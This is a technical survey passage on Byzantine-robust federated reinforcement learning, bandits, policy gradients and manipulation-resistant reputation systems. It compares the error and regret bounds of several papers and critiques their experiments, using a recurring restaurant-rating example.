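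The √α arises because the server uses the median of means, which averages the reports within groups and then takes the median of those averages, as one version of Byzantine-UCB does. The server uses at least 8αM groups so that liars can corrupt no more than an eighth of them. With 10,000 learners and α = 0.01, for example, there would be about 800 groups of 12 or 13, ignoring the extra groups added for confidence. Averaging makes the spread about 3.5 times smaller, but it may raise the share of contaminated numbers from 1% to 12.5%. The liars can therefore shift the result about 3.5 times as far as they could shift a plain median of reports that follow a bell curve.

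*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* replaces this rule with the kind of trimmed mean that Lugosi and Mendelson developed. The server splits the reports at random into two halves and uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit. It moves any report in the second half that falls outside these limits to the nearer one, then averages that half. This reduces the corruption term from √α to α√log(1/α).

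The paper also drops the simulator. Each learner now sees only one state-action pair per step, and visits some pairs much more often than others. If λ is the share of steps that a learner spends on the least visited pair, the error is at most of order

(1/√(λMT) + α√log(1/α)/√(λT)) / (1 − γ)^(5/2).

If a learner spends 1% of its steps on a state-action pair, it collects a hundredth of the data it would get by visiting only that pair, so its error there can be ten times as large.

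Setting M = 1 and α = 0 gives the bound for a lone learner. For a team of 2,000 in which 1% are adversarial (M = 2,000, α = 0.01), the first paper's bound is about 0.12 times the lone learner's and the second paper's is about 0.04 times, ignoring constants. The net benefit follows almost the same rule as in bandits, where the factor is α + 1/√M.

These bounds measure the error in the table, not regret. By a standard inequality, a learner that acts on a table whose largest error is e loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 could reduce that reward by up to 2, out of a possible total of 10.

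The second theorem allows any α below one half, but its trimming rule breaks down when α is above 1/16. The server sets the lower and upper limits a share of at least 8α in from each end of the sorted reports, so they meet in the middle when α is 1/16 and cross when it is larger. The rule also adds an allowance for confidence to this share, which is large in small teams. Suppose learners visit 50 state-action pairs equally often and γ = 0.9. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 40 million steps per learner and a team of at least 55, but with fewer than about 1,300 learners the limits cross even if nobody lies. The proof as written therefore doesn't cover smaller teams or larger shares of liars, though a different rule might well do so.

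### How much of the error is unavoidable

The second paper also proves that no server can avoid an error of order

α/((1 − γ)√T).

As in the bandit lower bound, liars can make two problems look the same, even to a server that sees every raw reward the learners report. Here each problem has one state and one action, so the only unknown is the average reward μ, and the action value is μ/(1 − γ). In the earlier example, with α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the liars could hide a difference of 0.0028 in average reward. For γ = 0.9, this becomes a difference of 0.028 in action value. In at least one of the two problems, the server's estimate must therefore be off by at least 0.014 at least half of the time.

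The main text of *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* leaves open whether the lower bound on error also grows when learners rarely visit a state-action pair, but an appendix proves that it does. The proof uses two actions, and each learner takes the informative one in only a share λ of its steps. The adversarial learners then have a much shorter record to falsify, and the unavoidable error rises to order α/((1 − γ)√(λT)).

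This lower bound matches the upper bound in α, λ and T, apart from logarithms, but the two differ by a factor of (1 − γ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.99. Both lower-bound constructions have only one state, so they don't show whether liars can do more harm by exploiting how errors spread between states.

The two constructions also do not show that any learner chooses badly. The first offers no choice of actions, and in the second the same action is best in both cases, so a learner could misjudge the action's value and still lose no reward. The bandit result does imply that liars can cause an unavoidable loss of reward, because a bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state.

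### States that only some learners see

So far, every learner could visit every state. But if the diners live in different parts of the region, some towns may have only a few visitors, and an honest majority across the whole team is no longer enough. Suppose ten of 100 diners lie and only 15 diners ever visit one town. If all ten liars are among those 15, no method can recover the truth about the town from their reports.

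*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* therefore requires an honest majority among the learners who can visit each state-action pair. For each pair, the server combines reports only from that group. In the error bound, the size of the smallest group replaces M, and λ becomes the lowest nonzero visiting rate. If every pair has at least 100 visitors, a team of 500 has the same guarantee as a team of 100 whose members can all visit every pair. The trimming rule's limits on α and team size apply to each group.

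The condition must hold for every pair, because an error about one remote town also distorts the values of the towns that lead to it. With γ = 0.9, 59% of the error can remain at a town five steps away.

The server also needs reliable information about which learners can visit which state-action pairs. If it relied on the learners' own reports, dishonest learners could all claim to have visited the pair with the fewest honest visitors. An appendix describes how to assign a committee of learners to each pair and choose their exploration so that they reach it. Whoever makes the assignments still has to keep dishonest learners from becoming a majority on any committee.

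### What the simulations test

The simulation in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* has ten states, five actions and γ = 0.5. Each liar adds 10,000 to its reports, while true action values are at most 2. Taking an ordinary mean of the reports gave large errors even when only 1% of 1,000 learners lied. With 10% liars, the robust method settled close to Q*, and got closer as the team grew from 50 to 500 to 1,000 learners. However, the theorem requires α below 1/16, and its formula gives more groups than there are learners at all three team sizes. The runs must have used other settings, so they support the approach rather than the theorem.

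*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* has a larger set of experiments. On a grid-world with 100 states and 50 actions, two liars among 2,000 learners made the ordinary mean unusable. The robust method stayed stable under four attacks by five liars, including one in which they sent −1,000,000 for every entry and a subtler one in which they sent the honest average plus one standard deviation. The results were almost identical across the attacks, which is not surprising with so few liars. The corruption term α√log(1/α) is about 0.006, well below the noise term 1/√M of 0.022, so even a much better attack might not have been visible.

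In the same experiments, raising the number of steps per epoch from 500 to 64,000 reduced the error by a factor of about ten, close to the predicted √128, or about 11. When the total amount of data was fixed, about 40 epochs gave the best results. Fewer epochs meant too few updates to the table, and more epochs made each update too noisy.

Four further tests, all with γ = 0.9, use standard small environments: walking beside a cliff, crossing a slippery frozen lake, driving a taxi and playing blackjack. The table shows the largest error in the final table when 0.25% of learners were adversarial.

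| Environment | 1,600 learners | 4,800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Frozen lake | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Taxi | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Blackjack | 0.19 | 0.16 |

If the error were proportional to 1/√M, tripling the team would divide it by 1.7. The error fell by slightly more than that in the first two environments and by less in the other two. The taxi figures are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives errors of 0.51 without liars and 0.60 with 1% liars for the same team of 1,600. In all four environments, 4,800 learners with 1% liars had a lower error than 1,600 honest learners.

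In these four tests, each learner observed each pair only once per epoch, so the tests cover the trimming rule but not the averaging over many observations that makes the corruption term vanish. Neither paper reports the error of a learner working alone, so the experiments show that a larger team does better than a smaller one but don't directly measure the net benefit of sharing data.

The main proof assumes independent observations, but each state in a trajectory depends on the one before. To extend the proof, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* has learners keep only every τ-th step, with τ large enough that the remaining observations are nearly independent. This multiplies the error bound by √τ. In a test problem with six states arranged in a ring, the theory gave τ = 140. With 8,400 steps per learner, the error was almost 5 when learners followed the theory, which left each of them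 with only 60 observations. The error was 0.02 when they kept every step, although the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Regret when learners have to explore

In Maity and Mitra's model, learners already have a fixed way of exploring, and nobody counts the reward they lose while they learn. Chen and colleagues count it. They consider episodes of L steps that always begin in the same state, such as a week's tour that starts in the same town, and let T be the number of episodes. If there are S states and A actions, each honest learner's regret compared with the best plan is at most of order

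(α + 1/√M) · L²·S·√(AT),

ignoring logarithms, for α up to about one third. This has the same factor α + 1/√M as RCLB's bound.

The server plans backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state and action, it asks every learner for an average, much as Maity and Mitra's server does, and builds a confidence interval around each average. It then finds the largest set of intervals that all overlap and averages the reports in that set. A liar can stay in the set only by sending a number close to what honest learners report. The server then adds a margin of error wide enough to allow for the remaining lies. This makes actions with little data look attractive, so learners try them.

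All honest learners follow the same plan in each episode, which keeps their visit counts roughly equal. The server can make little use of data that only a few learners have. It makes a new plan only after some learner has doubled its visits to some state and action at a given step. Adversarial learners could request new plans constantly, so the server accepts only a limited number of requests from each learner.

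The bound guarantees a smaller net benefit than the factor α + 1/√M suggests, because the best lone learner's regret grows with √S rather than S, and with a smaller power of L. For 100 states, the team's bound is lower than the lone learner's only if α + 1/√M is below about 0.1, even before allowing for L and constants. With 5% liars, that requires a team of at least 400. The actual regret may be much lower than the bound, but the proof doesn't show it.

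*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* describes its bound as the first in federated reinforcement learning to combine the full gain from collaboration with a corruption error that vanishes. Chen and colleagues' 2022 bound on regret already had comparable properties. The later paper adds a guarantee for Q-learning and a lower bound, and it covers learners who see different states.

### Learning from stored data

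Sometimes no participant can explore, as when hospitals have records of past treatments but can't try new ones just to learn. Chen and colleagues adapt their method to this case by subtracting the margin of error instead of adding it. Actions with little reliable data then look bad, so the resulting plan avoids them.

The server estimates the value of an action in a given state only if at least 2αM + 1 learners have data on it. With 100 hospitals and α = 0.1, that is 21 hospitals. If only 15 have tried a treatment on a certain kind of patient, the server treats its value as zero. The plan may miss a good treatment, and longer records from the same 15 hospitals will not help.

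This is the only permanent loss in the bound. It is at most 2L times the average number of these poorly covered choices per episode under the comparison plan. If the best plan has ten steps and includes one such choice in 5% of episodes, the permanent loss is at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, out of a possible total of 10. The rest of the loss vanishes as the honest learners supply more data. When they all have similar amounts, the rate again depends on α + 1/√M. The loss vanishes more slowly if the records rarely cover the situations that the best plan leads to, or if a few learners hold most of the data.

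### Policy gradients

Tables become impractical when there are too many states to list, as when a robot's joints can take any angle. Policy-gradient methods instead describe the learner's behaviour with a set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The learner acts for a while, estimates the gradient (the direction in which changing these numbers would raise the expected reward most), and changes them slightly in that direction.

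In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021), each learner sends the server a gradient averaged over B trajectories, where a trajectory is one complete run through the task. The server looks for a gradient that is close to more than half of the others, discards those far from it, and averages the rest. It then takes several steps using trajectories it samples itself.

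The guarantee is weaker than those for tabular methods. The method approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves the expected reward to first order. That policy may be the best one or only better than similar policies. The bound on the squared gradient also contains a corruption term of order α²/B, which shrinks if learners collect more trajectories per round but not if they run more rounds. The proof assumes a known limit on the error of a gradient estimate from a single trajectory.

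To bring the gradient down to a typical size g, each learner needs a number of trajectories of order

(M^(−2/3) + α^(4/3)) / g^(10/3).

An honest team therefore gains from every new member, but with a fixed share α of liars, the second term doesn't shrink as the team grows. The two terms are equal when M = 1/α². A team with 10% liars can do no better than about 100 honest learners, the same limit as in the bandit problem.

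In 2021 simulations with ten learners, three of them corrupted, unprotected versions of two older methods controlled a simulated running robot worse than a single learner did. Fan and colleagues' method did clearly better than a single learner, and about as well as it did when all ten learners were honest. It also beat the single learner when the corrupted learners knew its filter and kept their reports just inside the filter's limits. These simulations directly test whether sharing data has a net benefit, but the server was honest and had clean data of its own.

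Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, replace the fixed limit on gradient errors with the usual assumption of finite variance. With an honest server and α below one half, the number of trajectories per learner is of order

(√(α/M) + 1/M) / g³.

Each learner needs a minimum number of trajectories, however large the team is. The formula leaves out a smaller term that eventually dominates, so the number needed per learner appears to fall without limit as the team grows, even when the share of liars stays the same. In the first round, every learner must collect at least about α/g² trajectories to keep the corruption error below g². With α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, that is about 1,000 trajectories per learner, ignoring constants.

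The same paper gives a version without a server, in which the learners combine gradients themselves and then run a procedure to keep their settings close together. This version requires α below one quarter.

The table compares these guarantees, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that do not depend on M or α. In the last two rows, the middle column gives the number of trajectories each learner needs.

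| Method | Effect of team size and liars | What remains with more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* | Table error: √α + 1/√M | No permanent error |
| *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* | Table error: α + 1/√M | No permanent error if each pair has enough honest visitors |
| Chen and colleagues, exploring | Regret: α + 1/√M | Average regret per episode vanishes |
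| Chen and colleagues, stored data | Loss: α + 1/√M | Loss from poorly covered choices |
| Fan and colleagues | α^(4/3) + M^(−2/3) | Error set by the batch size |
| Jordan and colleagues, with a server | √(α/M) + 1/M, down to a fixed minimum | Error set by the batch size |

Unlike most of the bandit methods, the policy-gradient methods in both papers tolerate different learners being corrupted in different rounds, as when an attacker takes over new accounts every day. The server evaluates each round's gradients afresh, so it doesn't matter who lied before. But because it doesn't build up a long record for each learner, honest reports become more precise only if the batches grow. Maity and Mitra's proofs seem to require only a limit on the number of liars in each epoch. If so, their method could also withstand an attacker who changes accounts between epochs, though not one who corrupts a little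 of everyone's data within each epoch.

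## When learners have different goals or the environment keeps changing

Permanently adversarial learners do little damage when all honest learners face the same fixed problem, because the honest learners' averages move closer together as they collect data, which leaves the adversaries less room to mislead. If the honest learners have different goals, their averages stay apart however much data they collect. If the environment keeps changing, old data loses its value and nobody can build up a long record. In both cases, the extra regret from corruption can grow in proportion to T, the number of rounds.

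### How an honest learner comes to look like a liar

Suppose 99 diners rate a restaurant 0.7 on average and one more, who cannot eat chillies, rates it 0.4 on average. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, his average is six standard errors below theirs after 100 meals and 60 after 10,000. If we assume that all diners have the same tastes, only a liar or a broken sensor could produce such a gap, so more data makes this honest diner look more like an adversary.

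A median or trimmed mean ignores him, which doesn't harm the others. But if RCLB permanently drops his favourite and the best remaining restaurant is 0.1 worse for him each evening, he loses about 1,000 over 10,000 evenings, compared with about 10 if he learned alone.

Liars can do more damage when large groups disagree. Suppose 100 accounts all rate restaurant A 0.5, but half rate restaurant B 0.6 and half rate it 0.4. Ten of these accounts belong to liars who copy one of the groups.

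- If the liars copy the diners who like B, only 40 honest diners like it and 50 don't. The honest average for B is 0.489, so A is better for them overall.
- If the liars copy the diners who dislike B, the honest average is 0.511, so B is better.

The reports are the same in both cases, so if the server sends everyone to one restaurant, the average honest diner loses at least 0.0056 per evening in one of the cases. That is 56 over 10,000 evenings, compared with 7 in the earlier example where everyone had the same tastes, and about 5,600 over a million evenings, compared with 70. For two groups whose ratings differ by D, the same argument gives a loss of at least αDT/(4(1 − α)), which longer records cannot reduce.

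Sending everyone to one restaurant is a poor choice anyway. Whichever one the server picks, about half of the honest diners lose 0.1 every evening, which adds up to 1,000 each. They would do much better sharing data only with people who have the same tastes.

### What sharing is worth when tastes differ

Huang and colleagues work out the best possible gain from sharing when everyone is honest but the learners' unknown vectors differ by a typical amount σ. A lone learner's regret in their setting is about d√T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, sharing multiplies this by

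- 1/√M, the full benefit, if T is well below d/(Mσ²);
- σ√(T/d) if T is between d/(Mσ²) and d/σ²;
- 1, or no benefit, if T is well above d/σ².

With 100 learners, d = 1 and σ = 0.01, sharing cuts regret by a factor of ten in runs of up to about 100 rounds. In a run of 2,500 rounds it only halves the regret, and from about 10,000 rounds on it no longer changes the order of the regret. By then, a diner's own average is as close to his true taste as the other diners' average taste is.

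These results don't include liars, but we can estimate their effect roughly from the earlier calculation for the median. After n meals each, honest reports have a spread of about √(σ² + 1/n). For large n this is close to σ, so liars making up a tenth of the team can shift the median by about 0.14σ, and more meals won't remove that shift. But a typical diner's own taste differs from the median by about σ, several times as much, so honest differences force him to stop relying on the team before lies become his main problem.

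That calculation assumes tastes follow a bell curve. If instead 45 honest diners rate a restaurant 0.4 and another 45 rate it 0.6, ten liars can move the median from one value to the other.

### Sorting learners into groups

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, study a service that must infer which group each user belongs to. There are M users in G groups, and all members of a group have the same vector θ. Corrupted users imitate a group most of the time but occasionally alter their rewards, by at most C in total across all users.

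1. It starts with a network in which every user is linked to every other.
2. It estimates each user's θ, giving less weight to ratings of options about which it is still uncertain, since a false rating does the most damage there.
3. It cuts the link between two users when their estimates differ by more than noise and C could explain.
4. It treats users who are still connected, directly or through others, as one group, and pools their data to choose an option for each of them.

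The paper serves one user per round. For T rounds per user, its lower bound on regret, averaged over users, is of order

d√(GT/M) + dC/M.

If the groups are equal in size, each has M/G members, so the first term is the regret of an honest team of that size. The upper bound contains a similar term, plus the regret from finding the groups. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the variety of options, this added regret is about C√d/D² per user, where D is the smallest distance between two groups' vectors.

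Unlike the other terms, this one does not fall as the number of users grows. The adversary might direct all its corruption at one user, and the service doesn't know which one, so it needs enough data on every user to withstand the full corruption C. For 1,000 users in ten groups, with d = 5, C = 100, D = 0.5 and T = 10,000, this term is about 900. A lone learner's regret without corruption is about 500, so the bound guarantees a net benefit only over a longer run. Wang and colleagues call their bound nearly optimal because it matches the lower bound as T grows, but the two bounds differ much more in how they depend on C.

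To find corrupted users, the service compares an ordinary estimate of each user's θ with the robust estimate for that user's group, and flags the user if the two are too far apart. With high probability, every user flagged after the groups are correct is corrupted, so an honest diner with unusual tastes is unlikely to be flagged once the groups are correct. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the service catches every corrupted user, and one who lies rarely enough can stay below the threshold.

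The method detects inconsistency, so it might miss someone who lies consistently. A man who loves chillies but always reports hating them looks exactly like an honest member of another group. He does little harm to chilli lovers, because the service stops mixing his data with theirs. But an honest diner whose tastes change could look corrupted.

Wang and colleagues tested detection on artificial data and on data from Amazon, Yelp and the film site MovieLens. Corrupted users reversed their ratings during the first 20,000 of a million rounds and then behaved honestly. The score below is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

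| Data | Corrupted users | Score after 200,000 rounds | Score after a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| MovieLens | 10% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Amazon | 3.5% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Yelp | 30.9% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

According to the paper, the final score on the artificial data indicates that the method can identify most of the corrupted users. But with 900 honest users, that score also means that about 130 of them, on average, look more suspicious than a given corrupted user. On Yelp, the number is over 500 out of about 1,400. A site that banned people on this evidence would ban many honest members.

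The results for regret are better. On all four datasets, the method had lower regret than a robust method that learned about each user separately, so sharing data helped overall even with some users corrupted. It also beat methods that treated everyone as one group. Its advantage was smaller on the Amazon dataset, where few users were corrupted.

### When restaurants change

Suppose everyone has the same tastes, but the restaurants change their chefs every n evenings, which makes old ratings useless. We can apply the earlier lower bound to each period separately. If a tenth of the team are liars, they can cause a regret of about 0.07√n per period, relative to always choosing the better restaurant in that period. Over 10,000 evenings, the total regret is about 7 if the chefs never change, 70 if they change every 100 evenings and 700 if they change every evening.

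For a fixed n, the extra regret from corruption therefore grows in proportion to T. Sharing may still be worthwhile, because change also hurts a lone learner. With new chefs every 100 evenings, his worst-case regret rises from about 100 to about 1,000, the same factor of ten.

A more common approach lets rewards or losses change arbitrarily, as if an opponent chose them, but compares the learner only with the best single choice for the whole run. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies this case for distributed online gradient descent.

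1. The server announces a setting for the round.
2. Each honest learner finds out how its own loss depends on the setting, which is more than a bandit learner would see.
3. It takes a small step from the current setting in the direction that would have reduced its loss, and sends the result to the server.
4. The server combines the results by robust aggregation to get the next setting.

Regret is the average loss of the honest learners minus the loss they would have had under the best fixed setting. Without adversarial learners, ordinary averaging gives a regret of order √T after T rounds, or log T for bowl-shaped losses and suitable step sizes. Dong and colleagues prove that with adversarial learners, regret has an upper bound that grows in proportion to T, and they give an example in which regret grows that fast.

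In the example, one honest cook wants a chilli level of +1 and the other wants −1. Each cook's loss is half the squared distance from the preferred level. The best compromise is 0, where the honest cooks' average loss is 1/2. A liar sends the server whatever the first cook sends. Two of the three messages then always agree, so a median that starts at +1 stays there, where the honest cooks' average loss is 1. That is 1/2 more than at the best compromise, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is 5,000.

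The proof covers rules whose output differs from the honest average by at most a fixed multiple of the largest difference between an honest message and that average. Dong and colleagues show that seven known rules qualify: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, and Krum, centered clipping, Phocas and FABA, which discount outlying messages in other ways. The example has one liar among three, which is too many for two of these rules, since FABA requires α below one third and centered clipping requires α of at most 0.1. The paper states that the example extends to larger teams.

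A different rule would not help, because the server would receive the same messages if the second cook were the liar and the other two were honest, and the best setting would then be +1. Whatever setting the server chooses, its extra loss per round averages at least 1/8 over the two cases. Any method that chooses one common setting therefore has a regret of at least T/8 in one of them.

Nothing in this example changes over time. The linear part of the upper bound is proportional to the squared disagreement between honest learners, so it is zero if they agree exactly in every round, even if their losses change arbitrarily. The theorem is therefore mainly about disagreement, although change can make it worse by preventing learners from averaging their noise away.

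### Random disagreement

If honest losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution, honest learners disagree only by chance. Plain gradient descent with robust aggregation still fails, because it uses only information from the latest round. Suppose each of the two honest cooks tosses a coin every round to choose between +1 and −1, while the liar always asks for +1. The majority then asks for +1 three quarters of the time instead of half. The setting drifts to an average of 0.5, and the regret is at least T/8.

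Dong and colleagues solve this with momentum, where each honest learner bases its step on a running average of its past gradients, as in the distributed training method described earlier. For any α below one half, the regret is then of order √T with a constant step size and log T with a shrinking one.

However, this doesn't establish that a learner gains from joining a large team. Leaving out common factors, the bound is proportional to

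1/h + h·c²,

where h is the number of honest learners and c measures how far liars can shift the aggregation rule. The paper points to the 1/h as the benefit of collaboration. But with a fixed share of liars, the other part grows with the team. For the trimmed mean and α = 0.1, c is about 0.38, ignoring constants, so with 90 honest learners the expression is about 13, compared with 1 for a lone learner. The actual regret may be far lower. The growth probably comes from the proof, which has to bound the largest of h honest errors.

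The experiments used 30 learners, five of them corrupted. On artificial data with identical distributions across learners, momentum reduced regret from linear to sublinear. When the distributions differed, the robust methods without momentum had linear regret even with no corrupted learners, and momentum sometimes made it worse. The methods also did poorly at recognising handwritten digits when each digit's training images went to only three learners. In that setup, a rule that discounts outliers can discard every learner that has images of a particular digit.

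### Communities with dishonest members

The cooks' problem is hard because they must all accept the same setting, whereas a review site can give each person different advice. *Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) uses this freedom to study communities with dishonest members, different tastes and changing quality. One of its examples is an eBay seller who performs perfectly in some transactions, withholds goods in others, and has an accomplice who boosts his reputation.

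In their model, honest users belong to coalitions. Members of a coalition expect the same quality from a product if they try it at the same time, but its quality may change over time, and other coalitions may see it differently. The honest users need only be a constant fraction of the community, which can be less than half.

The guarantee concerns convergence time, which Kleinberg (2005), in *Online Decision Problems with Large Strategy Sets*, defines as the number of rounds after which average regret per round stays below a chosen level, up to a constant. For Awerbuch and Kleinberg's algorithm, this time grows as a power of the logarithm of the problem size, whereas for earlier methods it grew in proportion to the size. For 1,000 restaurants, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, so its square is only about 100.

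In return, the guarantee holds for honest users on average, not for each one, and it bounds regret per round by an arbitrarily small constant instead of bounding total regret at order √T. It also requires coalition members to agree exactly about expected quality.

*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) removes the last requirement. A service makes one decision at a time for a known user, who then reports a loss. Losses may change arbitrarily, and users may differ in any way. The guarantee compares the total loss of a set of users H with what H would have lost if all its members had followed the single best strategy throughout. It holds for every possible H at once, whether H is all the honest users or only those who dislike chillies, so the service never has to decide who is honest.

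The algorithm gives each restaurant its own filter, which learns for which users that restaurant should compete.

1. When a user arrives, each filter decides how far its restaurant takes part in this decision.
2. The service chooses among the participating restaurants, favouring those that have done well in the decisions they took part in.
3. After the user reports, each filter adjusts its policy. If a user keeps giving a restaurant bad reports, the filter withdraws it from that user's decisions, so those reports stop counting against it elsewhere.

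A good restaurant therefore keeps its standing among the people who like it, whatever others say. If a restaurant were much better for H than the service's choices, that restaurant's filter would learn to take part in the decisions of H's members, and the service would start to favour the restaurant.

Suppose users find out afterwards how good every restaurant would have been that evening. If the service tunes its settings to a group that makes up a share s of the users, Christiano's bound gives a regret per member of about

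√(T·(E/s + (log K)/(sM))),

where E = −s·log s − (1 − s)·log(1 − s). A lone learner's regret is about √(T·log K). For 1,000 users, 1,000 restaurants and 10,000 evenings, this gives the following figures, ignoring constants.

| Group's share of all users | Regret per member |
|---|---|
| 99% | 25 |
| 90% | 61 |
| 50% | 118 |
| 10% | 182 |
| 1% | 251 |
| Learning alone | 263 |

Even a small minority can gain, because finding the right group is easier than finding the right restaurant. The task is roughly like choosing among ten groups instead of 1,000 restaurants when the minority is a tenth of the users. The gain is modest, though, and the constants could cancel it.

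Another version of the algorithm does better when there are few liars, adding about √(αT) regret per user. For α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this is about 32, roughly three times the α√T that unlimited liars add when everyone has the same fixed problem.

Real diners see only the meal they ate, and Christiano proves that sharing data then helps very little at first. In the proof, a coin toss decides whether each diner would enjoy a given restaurant, and a second visit is always disappointing. After K/2 evenings, at least half of the diners have never tried a certain restaurant, and about half of those would have enjoyed it every time. These people, about a quarter of the total, could have enjoyed every evening but were disappointed on about half of them.

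With 1,000 restaurants, therefore, no method can guarantee much during the first 500 evenings, even if nobody lies. The proof can pick H afterwards because the guarantee must hold for every set. Awerbuch and Kleinberg avoid this limit by assuming that coalition members expect the same quality, so members can learn what to expect from each other's meals.

Knowing who is friends with whom can greatly reduce the harm from manipulation. When users see every restaurant's quality, this version of Christiano's bound replaces the share of manipulators with the share of friendships between H and outsiders, plus a term of order (log k)/k if everyone has k friends. Suppose 30% of accounts are fake, everyone has 200 friends, and only 1% of friendships link an honest user to a fake account. The extra regret over 10,000 evenings then falls from about 55 to about 19, again ignoring constants.

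In a related problem, users decide separately whether to try each restaurant or film. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives an algorithm which guarantees that any set of honest users does nearly as well as if it had known the best set of items in advance. The later thesis gives a regret of about T^(2/3) per user over T decisions each, when there are at least as many users as items, and a lower bound that corresponds to about √T. For 10,000 decisions per user, these are about 460 and 100. The algorithm is slow because at every step it solves an optimisation problem that takes more than quadratic time in the number of users.

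All of Christiano's bounds limit the damage per dishonest account, however many false reviews the account posts. They don't stop an attacker from opening more accounts. He suggests charging each new user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that honest users lose nothing overall when manipulators join, but leaves open how to design such a scheme.
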